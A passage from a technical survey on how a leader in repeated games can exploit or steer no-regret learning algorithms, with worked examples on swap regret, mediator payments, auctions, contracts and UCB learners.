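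Formally, a schedule is a list of steps $(\alpha_1, t_1), \dots, (\alpha_k, t_k)$, where the leader plays the mixed strategy $\alpha_i$ for a share $t_i$ of the rounds. The point starts at the origin, $P_0 = 0$, and moves in a straight line during each step:

$$P_i = P_{i-1} + t_i\,\big(u(\alpha_i, b_1), \dots, u(\alpha_i, b_N)\big).$$

If a step would cross from one region to another, the leader splits it in two at the border, so that the learner plays a single action $b_{(i)}$ throughout each step. The leader's average payoff is then $\sum_i t_i\, w(\alpha_i, b_{(i)})$, and it seeks the path that maximizes this average. Deng and colleagues prove that, in long games, the best path gives the highest average a schedule can guarantee against every mean-based learner, up to an arbitrarily small loss.

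Only the differences between totals matter, so the state of the Top and Bottom game can be plotted as a point on a plane. The first coordinate is Left's lead over Right, and the second is Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top moves the point by (0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom moves it by (−1, 1). The learner plays Right when both coordinates are negative, and otherwise plays whichever of Left and Mid has the larger lead. Under the schedule, the point moves from the origin to (50, −500), in the region where the learner plays Left. It then turns, crosses into Right's region at (0, −450), and ends at (−450, 0), on the border with Mid's region.

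A leader who commits to the even mix reaches the same place, apart from random variation, by going straight along the border between Right and Mid. It plays Top about 500 times. If the learner keeps to Right, the leader loses 2 points each time, which cancels everything it earns from Bottom. The shaper plays Top just as often, but in Left's region, where it loses nothing by doing so.

Varying the policy doesn't by itself earn the leader more. While the point stays in one region, the learner's action doesn't change, so the leader could replace any two steps with their average, reach the same point and earn the same total. A path that never leaves its first region is therefore equivalent to a single commitment and earns the leader at most the Stackelberg value, so the leader has to move the point into another region to earn more.

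A gradient learner keeps no totals, so its state is its current policy, and the leader's moves determine which way that policy shifts. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024) treats this as a nonlinear control problem. In the simplest case it considers, the leader's payoff depends only on what the learner does, so the leader only has to steer the learner to the strategy that is best for the leader. More generally, a leader may want to move the learner and then keep it in place, move it and then benefit while it drifts back, or keep it moving throughout the game.

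### Teach, then hold

A learner is easiest to hold in place at an equilibrium, because it has no reason to leave. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator who watches a repeated game and can pay the players but not fine them. The mediator is the leader here, and influences the game through payments instead of moves. It wants the players to settle on a particular equilibrium and its average payment to fall towards zero. The mediator assumes only that the players are no-regret learners.

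In the stag hunt, the mediator may have to pay almost nothing. If two fictitious-play learners have both hunted hare for 30 rounds, stag is 60 points behind, as before. The mediator then promises 3 points to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag beside a hare hunter would now earn 4 instead of 1, so stag gains a point per round on hare and catches up after 60 rounds. The mediator pays nothing during those rounds because nobody hunts stag, and nothing once both players have switched because nobody hunts stag alone, except perhaps for a round or two around the tie. It can then withdraw the promise, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium. This works only if the learners count payments they could have collected but didn't.

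Zhang and colleagues' general rule covers equilibria that need more support, such as one in which a player is indifferent between its part and something else. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $d_j$ be the probability that player $j$ plays its part in the target equilibrium. The mediator pays player $i$

$$d_i\Big(1 + \alpha - \prod_{j \ne i} d_j\Big).$$

A player who does its part receives a small bonus $\alpha$ if everyone else does theirs, and $1+\alpha$ if somebody doesn't. The extra 1 covers any loss the player could suffer from another's deviation, so doing its part is better than any alternative by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do.

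As with a tilted commitment, every deviation adds to the player's regret, here by at least $\alpha$. If regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R(T)$, a player deviates in at most a share $R(T)/(\alpha T)$ of the rounds, up to a constant. The average payment is at most the bonus plus the share of rounds in which somebody else deviates. A larger bonus makes the players settle faster but costs more, and the best compromise is to set $\alpha$ near the square root of $R(T)/T$. For players whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, both the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing both by a factor of ten requires a game ten thousand times longer.

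The mediator's total payments still grow, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough in every game. Suppose two players can coordinate on either of two equilibria and are currently at the one the mediator dislikes. They might stay there in every round where it is still an equilibrium with the promised payments included, and in other rounds play a combination of actions that costs the mediator more than half a unit. A budget of $B$ runs out after at most $2B$ such rounds, and the players can then stay at the original equilibrium permanently. Their regret stays low enough throughout for them to count as no-regret learners.

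The rule also works only if the mediator knows how the players would have acted in every situation. In games with several moves, it may see only the moves they made. Zhang and colleagues show that, in this case, no fixed cap on the payment per round allows steering in every game, but steering is possible if the cap can grow with the length of the game.

In the simple case, the mediator applies the same rule in every round, so by the definitions used here its policy is fixed, even though the players see the payments fade. Withdrawing the promise once they have settled is a change of policy. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes a clearer example of shaping, in which the mediator does not know the players' payoffs at the start. It uses payments in some rounds to learn those payoffs, and payments and recommendations in others to steer the players. The players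 receive a signal showing which kind of round they are in, so that what they learn in one kind does not distort their play in the other.

All this relies on the players staying at the target once the payments have nearly stopped. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), which also lets the mediator influence players through the information it gives them, includes a game where payments that vanish on average cannot bring the players to the mediator's target, so the mediator has to keep paying at a constant average rate.

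### Teach, then exploit

The seller studied by Braverman and colleagues profits from habits that hurt the buyer. In their worked example, the buyer values the item at 1/4 in half of the rounds, at 1/2 in a quarter, and at 1 in the remaining quarter. A seller who posts one price can earn at most 1/4 per round, which it gets by charging 1/4 and always selling, charging 1/2 and selling half the time, or charging 1 and selling a quarter of the time.

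Suppose instead that there are 1,200 rounds and the buyer can bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing, and a bid of 1 gets the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 afterwards. The buyer is mean-based and keeps separate totals for each of the three values it might have.

When its value is 1, the buyer never loses by bidding 1, so it always buys. When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 from each free item and later loses 1/2 on each item it pays for, so its total gain from bidding 1 stays positive until the last round. When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time, so the total reaches zero after round 800. From round 601 to round 800, the buyer pays 1 whatever its value, and the seller earns 200. After that, the buyer buys only when its value is 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, and the seller earns another 200. The seller earns about 400 in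 total, compared with 300 from the best fixed price.

Braverman and colleagues argue that paying 1 for something worth 1/2 is an obvious mistake only to someone who knows the seller's plan. During the game, the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary, and a buyer who decides by long-run totals treats them as temporary until those totals no longer favor buying.

The seller can take nearly the full value of the goods, about 600 in this example, by offering more possible bids. Each bid is generous at first and overpriced later, and the seller staggers the changes so that the buyer purchases in almost every round but ends with almost no net gain. The seller can set the timetable in advance, and the same timetable works for any distribution of the buyer's values.

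The scheme works only if the buyer will consider bidding more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer won't, a seller can still profit by lowering the price over time. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400 and costs 1/4. A buyer with value 1 gains 1/2 per item by bidding 1/2. After round 400 it would gain 3/4 per item by bidding 1/4, but the total gain from that bid doesn't catch up until round 1,200, when the game ends. The buyer therefore keeps paying 1/2 throughout, although it could have paid 1/4 for the last two thirds of the game. Revenue comes to about 350, provided the buyer also bids 1/2 early on when its value is 1/2, which gains it nothing.

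Employers can use a similar tactic. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a worker chooses between no effort, moderate effort and high effort. These cost the worker 0, 1/6 and 1/2, and the project succeeds with probability 0, 1/2 and 1, respectively. The employer earns 1 from each success and pays the worker a share of it. The best constant shares, 1/3 and 2/3, each leave the employer with 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

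A better plan is to pay slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. During the first half, a mean-based worker makes a high effort and the employer earns about 200. When the pay stops, high and moderate effort each have a total payoff of about 100. High effort now loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the worker switches to moderate effort. The total for moderate effort takes 600 rounds to fall to zero, and during those rounds the worker succeeds half the time for no pay. The employer earns another 300, which makes 500 overall. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the worker falls to lower-effort actions once the pay stops.

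For projects that simply succeed or fail, they prove that no other way of varying the contract does better against a mean-based worker. The worker in this example ends with about nothing, but in some contracting problems both sides earn more from the best changing contract than from the best constant one. A worker who learns from totals can therefore be better off when the employer exploits how it learns. As with Top and Bottom, the employer has to time the switch, and its advantage shrinks if it is unsure when the relationship will end.

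### Perpetual cycling

A leader can repeat a profitable manoeuvre indefinitely if returning the learner to its starting point loses less than the manoeuvre gains. This is easiest when the learner has a short memory. *Dynamic Exploitation of Myopic Best Response* (Schipper, 2019) considers two firms that choose how much to produce. One of them always best-responds to the other's previous choice. The market price is 109 minus total output, but never below zero, and each unit costs 1 to make. If both firms produce their equilibrium quantity of 36, they earn 1,296 each. A Stackelberg leader produces 54 and earns 1,458.

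In an experiment with a computer as the second firm, one participant kept cycling through the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42. Without the noise the experimenters added to the computer's choices, the cycle runs as follows.

| Leader's output | Learner's output | Price | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | 0 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 39 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 36 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 40 | 1,638 |

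The leader first floods the market at a small loss. The learner responds by producing nothing, which leaves the leader alone in the market for a round. As the learner resumes production, the leader cuts its own output to keep the price up. When the learner's output reaches 33, the leader floods the market again. The leader's average profit is 1,520, compared with 1,458 for the Stackelberg leader and the 1,522 that Schipper calculates for the best possible cycle. The learner's average profit is about 421.

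The cycle depends on the price floor. If the price could go negative, flooding the market would cost the leader 3,564 instead of 108, and its average profit would drop to 656. The cycle also depends on the learner's short memory. Schipper relays a reviewer's suggestion that fictitious play would be much harder to manipulate with a cycle. A single round of flooding would hardly change the long-run average that fictitious play responds to.

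Against a learner that keeps totals, a cycle of constant length must return the differences between the totals to their starting values. No mixture of Top and Bottom does this in Deng and colleagues' game. The leader could still repeat the manoeuvre by making each cycle much longer than the last, since the map looks the same at every scale. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best path always either starts at the origin and has at most $N$ steps, or is a loop of at most $N$ steps that ends where it began or at the same position on a larger scale.

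Sometimes the learner is easy to reset but each cycle earns very little. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the example of a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who learns. If the kicker gets 1 point for a goal and −1 for a save, and scores exactly when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, then picking a side at random averages zero. If the kicker shoots left, the goalkeeper becomes slightly more likely to dive left on the next kick, say with probability 0.505. Shooting right then earns the kicker 0.01 on average. It also cancels the effect of the first kick on the goalkeeper's totals, so the kicker can start again.

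Over 10,000 kicks, this adds up to 50 points. In a longer contest, a no-regret goalkeeper has to react less to each kick. If it leans a tenth as far over a million kicks, the kicker gains 500 points in total, but only 0.0005 per kick. At the standard learning rate, the total gain grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gain approaches zero. Random errors in the goalkeeper's record of past kicks do not necessarily prevent the kicker from gaining this way. But if the errors accumulate fast enough, the goalkeeper becomes almost certain to dive one way, and a single kick hardly changes that.

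## When a fixed commitment cannot be beaten

The advantage from playing Top and then Bottom does not fade in longer games, unlike the penalty taker's average gain. Deng and colleagues proved that the leader cannot gain such a lasting advantage against a no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum, if the learner also has no swap regret, or if the learner has only two actions. In each of these cases, the leader earns at most $V_S T + o(T)$ over $T$ rounds, whatever sequence it plays.

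### Constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to the same number $c$ in every cell. Let the leader play any sequence it likes, and let $\bar p$ be the mixed strategy with the same overall frequencies. A no-regret learner earns at least what its best single action would have earned, less $o(T)$. The leader gets what is left, which is at most

$$cT - \max_b u(\bar p, b)\,T + o(T) = \min_b w(\bar p, b)\,T + o(T).$$

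The leader could have earned $\min_b w(\bar p, b)$ per round by committing to $\bar p$, so this amount is at most the Stackelberg value. The bound depends only on how often the leader played each action, so the order of the leader's moves doesn't matter.

The leader can therefore gain no more from timing than the learner's regret, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note for zero-sum games. Over 10,000 penalty kicks, Hartline's bound limits the total regret of multiplicative weights to about 333 points, so the kicker can gain at most that much from the timing of shots.

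If the learner's regret does not vanish, the leader's average payoff is no longer limited to the Stackelberg value. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives the example of matching pennies, in which the leader earns 1 if the two choices differ and nothing if they match. The Stackelberg value is 1/2, but a leader who can predict a learner that never randomises earns 1 in every round.

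### Sorting the rounds by the learner's action

In games that are not constant-sum, the leader may gain without the learner losing, so the learner's total says little about the leader's. Deng and colleagues' proof for learners without swap regret instead divides the record of play into groups, one for each of the learner's actions. Suppose the learner played action $b$ in $n_b$ rounds, and let $p^b$ be the leader's frequencies in those rounds alone. The leader's total is then

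$$\sum_b n_b\, w(p^b, b).$$

Each group can be treated as a separate game where the leader committed to $p^b$ and the learner always replied with $b$. If $b$ is a best response to $p^b$, the leader averaged at most the Stackelberg value in that group, by definition. Otherwise, the learner would have earned more by replacing $b$ with a better action throughout the group, and the difference counts towards its swap regret. A no-swap-regret learner can lose only $o(T)$ this way. If the learner randomises, the same argument works if each round is split among the groups according to the learner's probabilities.

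A group in which the reply was only slightly worse than the best one needs more care. Hartline asks how much the leader could earn from a learner that tolerates a shortfall of $r$ per round. The answer comes from the same linear programs that give the Stackelberg value, with each constraint loosened by $r$. Loosening a linear program this way raises its solution at a limited rate, so there is some constant $K$, which depends on the game, such that

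$$\text{leader's average} \le V_S + K\,\frac{R_{\text{swap}}}{T}.$$

The 1,000 rounds of Top and then Bottom show why external regret does not give this protection. The last three columns show what the learner would have earned in each group if it had played a different action throughout.

| Learner's action | Rounds | Leader's play | Learner earned | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
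| Left | 1–550 | 500 Top, 50 Bottom | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| Right | 551–1,000 | 450 Bottom | 0 | −450 | 450 | 0 |
| Both groups | 1–1,000 | 500 Top, 500 Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

External regret depends only on the bottom row and is zero. Swap regret depends on each group separately. The learner could not have improved on Left in the first group, but it would have gained 450 points by playing Mid instead of Right in the second. In the bottom row, Mid's losses from the first 550 rounds cancel that gain.

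In this game, $K$ is 2. If the learner tolerated a shortfall of $r$ when playing Right, the leader could play Top with probability $(1-r)/2$ instead of 1/2 and earn $2r$. The learner's swap regret is 0.45 points per round, so the leader can average at most 0.9, which is what it earned.

Against a learner without swap regret, the same schedule would have left the leader about 900 points down instead of 900 up. In Blum and Mansour's construction, the copy of the algorithm attached to Right learns only from rounds in which the learner plays Right. The leader plays Bottom in all of those rounds, so Mid looks better almost at once. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the leader loses 2 points in nearly every one of the last 450 rounds.

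The protection can take many rounds to work. Hartline shows that when the copies use multiplicative weights, this construction has a swap regret of at most $2kh\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ per round, where $k$ is the number of actions and $h$ the range of payoffs. In the Top and Bottom game, this bound limits the leader's average to 0.025 over a million rounds, but only to about 0.8 over a thousand.

The constant $K$ can also be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is zero because a best-responding learner plays Right whenever the leader might play Up. But the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left against Up, so $K$ is 100, and a swap regret of 0.001 per round allows the leader to earn 0.1 per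 round. If the learner has tuned its algorithm for payoffs of up to 1, Hartline's bound guarantees regret this low only after about 11 million rounds.

### Two actions

If the learner has only two actions, low external regret is enough, because it then implies low swap regret. So in the battle of the sexes or the stag hunt, a leader facing multiplicative weights cannot gain anything lasting by varying its play. The same learner can be exploited in the Top and Bottom game, where it has three actions.

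Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma does not contradict Deng and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem does not cover a learner with as much regret as the one being extorted. The learner there has two actions, and Press and Dyson's leader can earn 3.73 per round when the one-round Stackelberg value is 1. A learner that always cooperates with this extortioner earns 1.91 per round, but it would have earned 3.55 by defecting against the same moves. Its regret is therefore 1.64 points per round, even if cooperating is the sensible reply to an extortioner who reacts.

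The buyer in Braverman and colleagues' example had only two possible bids and no external regret, yet the seller earned 400 over 1,200 rounds, when the best fixed price would have earned 300. This buyer differs from the learners above because it knows how much it values the item in each round and the seller does not.

### Learners with private information

Game theorists call such a private value the player's type, and a game with types a Bayesian game. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) looked for a version of swap regret that would protect learners in these games. They show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not protect them, and the buyer's record helps to explain why.

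The item was free for 600 rounds and cost 1 afterwards. With a value of 1/2, the buyer bought in every round. Sorting by that type's own action therefore puts all 1,200 rounds in one group, where its gains from the free items equal its losses from the overpriced ones, so it has no swap regret. The other two types have none either. But with a value of 1/4, the buyer stopped buying after round 800, so its behaviour across all types followed one plan before that point and another after it. In the last 400 rounds, when the price was always 1, it should not have bought at a value of 1/2. The seller's extra 100 points all come from these rounds.

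The solution is to sort the rounds by complete plans, which specify an action for every type. But the plan is ambiguous when the learner randomises. Suppose each of two types buys with probability 1/2. The learner might be mixing "both buy" with "neither buys", or "only the first buys" with "only the second buys". Its behaviour is the same in both cases, but replacing one plan with another could have very different results.

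Mansour and colleagues choose whichever reading is most favourable to the learner. Let $x_t$ be the learner's behaviour in round $t$, and let $\rho_t$ be any distribution over plans that would produce it. Their polytope swap regret is

$$R_{\text{poly}} = \min_{\rho_1, \dots, \rho_T}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(p_t, \pi(\rho_t)) - u(p_t, x_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ replaces each plan with another. They prove that if this quantity is $o(T)$, the leader earns at most the Stackelberg value per round, up to a vanishing amount. The learner may have to consider a huge number of plans. With ten possible bids and three values there are 1,000, and with ten values there are ten billion.

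Mansour and colleagues left open whether a learner needs low polytope swap regret to be safe. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) proved in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* that Bayesian learners need low polytope swap regret if the leader may have any number of actions. In a game of fixed size, however, some learners with high polytope swap regret are still safe.

In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found a necessary and sufficient condition for a fixed commitment to be unbeatable when the learner sees the leader's actions. They divide the average joint play into a set of commitments by the leader, each paired with a fixed reply, that together produce the same average. These commitments need not correspond to any actual group of rounds. Profile swap regret is what the learner would gain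 by best-responding to each commitment, under the division that makes this gain smallest. When it is zero, the average is the same as if the leader had made several commitments and the learner had best-responded to each, so the leader cannot have averaged more than the Stackelberg value.

Polytope swap regret remains the right condition for learners who see only the payoffs their own options would have given. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that keeps profile swap regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. However, computing the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method for it.

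In some markets, bidders need less elaborate protection. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, suitably designed bidding rules with low external regret are already robust against a seller who maximises revenue. In auctions with budgets, even a one-line deterministic rule is robust under a mild assumption about the bidder's values.

### Several learners

With more than one learner, the leader may not even be able to secure the Stackelberg value. The learners respond to each other as well as to the leader, so the usual definition of that value assumes that they reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves after the leader commits. If there are several equilibria, a cautious leader assumes the learners will reach the one that is worst for the leader.

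*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that even this can be too optimistic. In its counterexample, two learners each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. The leader has only one action, so it cannot influence the learners. It earns 1 if the first learner plays A and the second plays B, loses 1 if they do the reverse, and gets nothing if they match. The learners' game has three Nash equilibria: both play A, both play B, or both toss a coin. The leader averages zero in each. But D'Andrea constructs two learning rules that make the learners repeat the following cycle.

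| Round | First learner | Second learner | Each learner earns | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | 0 | −1 |

The leader averages −1/3, although neither learner has any swap regret. For example, in the rounds when the first learner plays B, the second plays B once and A once, so the first would gain nothing by switching to A.

The cycle is an example of a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator picked one of the three rows at random and privately told each learner its part, neither could gain by disobeying, even though their actions are not independent. D'Andrea therefore defines a correlated Stackelberg value, for which the leader assumes that the learners will respond to its commitment with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the leader. In this game the value is −1/3. D'Andrea proves that a leader who holds the best such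 commitment can secure at least this value, less any small margin, in long enough games against learners with no internal regret. Internal regret is similar to swap regret but considers replacing only one action at a time.

In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) ask whether several learners can prevent a leader from doing better by varying its play than by using the best fixed mixture against the same learners. They show that it is not enough for each learner to avoid swap regret individually.

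In their example, the leader chooses 0 or 1. Two learners each want to match the leader's choice, while the leader wants them to differ. Both use the same Blum–Mansour algorithm and see the same history, so they play 1 with the same probability $p$ but draw their actions independently. They differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 1/2. If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, $p$ stays very close to 1/2. If it tosses a coin in every round, one number will by chance come up more often, and the learners will lean towards it. Other fixed mixtures have the same problem. The proof guarantees the alternating leader an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, but this advantage does not vanish as the game gets longer.

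Collina and colleagues then design algorithms that do protect the learners jointly. In every round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game and play their strategies from it. They must know each other's payoffs, but not the leader's, and all of them must follow the procedure. In an extended version, a learner that detects another's defection switches permanently to an algorithm that limits its swap regret without the others' cooperation.

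Computing an equilibrium in every round may take impractically long in large games, and Collina and colleagues show that no general method avoids this difficulty. Their proof uses a leader who can collect whatever a learner would gain by changing its action. This leader profits whenever the learners are out of equilibrium, so learners who keep its profit near zero must in effect find approximate Nash equilibria.

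### Choosing an algorithm

A learner that sticks to one algorithm has also made a commitment, and a leader who knows the algorithm can respond with the sequence of play that is best for the leader. In January 2026, Hartline defined an algorithm as manipulable if there is some game, and some strategy for the leader, in which the leader's average payoff exceeds the Stackelberg value by an amount that does not vanish. Because one such game is enough, multiplicative weights is manipulable, even though no leader can gain a lasting advantage over it in a two-action game without private types.

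Mansour and colleagues proved that any lasting swap regret makes an algorithm manipulable in ordinary games with one learner. They take a sequence of payoffs on which the learner has swap regret $R$ and construct a game in which a leader earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value. The learner's payoffs come from that sequence, and the leader's payoff is half of what the learner would gain by making the swap.

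Suppose a learner's rule leads it to match a leader who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. As before, the learner would gain a point per round by replacing each action with the one that beats it. Let the leader's payoff be half the learner's gain from this swap, which is 1/2 when the leader wins or ties and −1 when it loses. The leader then earns 1/2 per round by cycling but at most zero by committing to a fixed strategy, because a learner who best-responds has nothing to gain from any swap.

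A learner that avoids manipulation may still earn less than it could. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare algorithms by what they earn a learner that does not know the leader's payoffs. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much per round in the long run against every possible leader, and strictly more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

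An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run patterns of joint play that a leader could bring about against it. The leader chooses the pattern it likes best. If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, which consists of commitments paired with best responses, and averages of these pairs. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm includes at least these patterns.

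The extra items on the menu can hurt the learner. In the free-fall contract of Guruganesh and colleagues, the worker makes a moderate effort without pay for 600 rounds, losing 1/6 of a point each round. Its swap regret is about 100 points. It finishes with a total payoff of zero, the least that a leader can force on any no-regret learner in that game. If this item were removed from the menu, the employer would choose another, which would leave the worker with at least as much. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider use the same worker to prove that multiplicative weights and a broad family of related algorithms are dominated in some games. Algorithms without swap regret are always Pareto-optimal.

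Many other learning rules are also Pareto-optimal, because protection against swap regret lowers a learner's payoff against some leaders. In the battle of the sexes, if the leader commits to the opera, a learner without swap regret ends up there too and earns 1 per round. A learner that goes to the football every time earns 2, because this leader would rather join it than spend the evening alone. This rule is Pareto-optimal too, but it earns nothing against a leader who prefers the opera even without company, so the better choice depends on which leader the learner expects to meet.

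The learner can also earn less because it cannot be shaped. Suppose that in the Top and Bottom game the learner receives an extra point whenever the leader plays Bottom, whatever the learner plays, and the leader earns 0.01 when it plays Top and the learner plays Left. The extra point does not change which action is best for the learner. The leader's best commitment is now to play Top in every round, which earns the leader 0.01 and the learner 0.1. Against a learner that goes by totals, the leader would again play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The leader would average about 0.9, and the learner 0.5.

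The learner's swap regret is still 450, because Mid would have earned it 450 more points against the same moves. But the leader would not have played Bottom for long if the learner had responded with Mid.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider show how a learner can accept an arrangement like this one while refusing others. The learner starts with the menu of a no-swap-regret algorithm and adds any outcomes that give it no external regret and more than the minimum it can guarantee itself. A leader signals in the opening rounds which outcome it wants, and both players then follow a schedule that produces it. If the leader departs from the schedule, the learner switches to the no-swap-regret algorithm for the rest of the game. The resulting algorithm is Pareto-optimal. If any added outcomes involve swap regret, it is also manipulable, since some leader would earn more from them than from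 any commitment.

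## How much more shaping can earn

In Deng and colleagues' game, a leader who switches from Top to Bottom halfway through earns more than the best commitment would, and doubling the length of the game doubles this gain. The penalty taker's gain grows only as the square root of the number of kicks. In the long run, a gain changes the leader's earnings per round only if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

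### What makes a gain last

Lasting gains against a no-regret learner depend on the players' payoffs, on how many actions the learner has, and on how slowly it forgets.

When payoffs are strictly opposed, the learner's regret limits the leader's gain from shaping. Payoffs in the Top and Bottom game are not strictly opposed, and *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) confirms that the leader profits there while the learner's external regret stays sublinear. The paper concludes that mean-based learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable. That conclusion is fair if exploitability is judged by external regret, but the same learner has high swap regret.

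The number of actions matters because the leader profits when the learner plays Right, a compromise that is not the best reply to either Top or Bottom. A learner with two actions has no such compromise, unless it also has private information, as Braverman and colleagues' buyer does.

Slow forgetting keeps the learner on Right while Mid recovers. The gradient learner, by contrast, keeps no totals. After a long run of Top it always plays Left, and with a step size of 0.1, each round of Bottom then moves 0.1 of probability from Left to Mid. Within ten rounds it plays Mid every time, without ever having tried Right, and the leader loses 2 points per round from then on. Forgetting does not always protect the learner, since Schipper's firm remembered only one round and lost out to a repeated cycle, but that firm's regret did not vanish either. Slow forgetting can also hinder a leader who must find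 its best commitment by experiment. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), this can take exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner.

Even with all three features, shaping may earn no more than commitment. If the hunters in the stag hunt had a useless third action, a leader who committed to stag would still get 4, the highest payoff in the game.

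### Learners who see only their own payoffs

Many learners find out only what their chosen action paid. A popular rule for this situation is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". The learner records the average payoff $\hat\mu_j$ of each action $j$ and the number of times $N_j$ it has tried it, and in round $t$ it plays the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_j + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_j}}.$$

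The second term is a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its size. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) describes a leader who steers these averages and counts. The leader knows both players' payoffs and can see the learner's records. It first makes one action yield high payoffs for the learner, then switches to a strategy that exploits the learner's high estimate of that action.

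Their demonstration uses the following game, with the leader's payoff first and the actions renamed here.

| | Learner: Target | Learner: Other |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Bait | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader: Trap | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader can commit to Trap with a probability of up to 10/11 before Other becomes the better reply, so the Stackelberg value is 10/11, or about 181,800 points over 200,000 rounds. In the demonstration, the leader instead played Bait until the learner had sampled Target 1,000 times, then switched to Trap. The learner stayed with Target for another 3,526 rounds, although Other would have given it 0.1 more each time. By then, Target's average had fallen to 0.57, and the bonus for the neglected Other had grown to 0.58.

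The leader gained about 320 points more than the Stackelberg value from the trap over those rounds, but it had given up about 910 during the baiting. After the learner escaped, the leader returned to the 10/11 commitment and finished with 150,188 points. Kocabay and colleagues report an advantage of about 55,000 over a leader who held that commitment throughout and earned only 95,009. But the 10/11 commitment left the learner exactly at a tie, so it chose Target only about half the time. Playing Trap 90 per cent of the time would have broken the tie and earned the leader roughly 177,000.

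In general, the plan beats the Stackelberg value if

$$\Delta\,(L - V_S) > \tau\,(V_S - H),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of rounds up to the switch, $\Delta$ the number of rounds the learner stays trapped, $L$ the leader's payoff per round in the trap and $H$ its worst payoff per round while baiting. If the trap lasts for a fixed share of the game and the baiting takes only about $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ rounds, the gain grows in proportion to $T$. Kocabay and colleagues assume such a long trap and do not derive it. With $c$ fixed, the bonus for a neglected action grows without limit, so a single uninterrupted trap cannot keep pace with an ever longer game. In their tests on random games with ten actions each, the trap lasted two rounds and the leader earned 2,107 points, against 9,897 from the ordinary commitment. A learner that checked for sudden drops in its payoff escaped the demonstration trap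 after three rounds.

The leader can still make a lasting gain if it uses its information to time its moves. It can play Trap almost always and switch to Bait only in the rounds when the learner is about to try Other. Other then always gives the learner a payoff of 0, while Target's average stays near 0.45. With $c = 0.2$, as in the demonstration, the learner tries Other three times in 200,000 rounds. The leader earns nearly 200,000 points, about 0.09 per round above the Stackelberg value. Having only two actions does not protect this learner, because UCB guarantees low regret only when each action's payoffs come from an unchanging distribution. Always playing Other against the same leader moves would have earned the learner about 0.1 more per round.

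### What fixed play collects

In zero-sum games, the contributions of fixed and changing play separate neatly. Let $V$ be the value of the game, the payoff per round that the leader can secure against anyone. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, study how much the leader can collect above $VT$ from learners in the "follow the regularised leader" family. Such a learner keeps a vector $S$ of running totals and plays the mixture $y$ that maximises

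$$\eta \sum_i S_i\, y_i - h(y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ is a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. If the penalty is negative entropy, this is multiplicative weights, with each action's probability proportional to $e^{\eta S_i}$. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, had already worked out this case.

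Suppose the leader holds a mixture that secures $V$. Of the learner's $m$ replies, $k$ tie for best, and reply $i$ costs the learner $\delta_i$ more per round than those. After $t$ rounds its total trails by $\delta_i t$, so the learner plays it with probability

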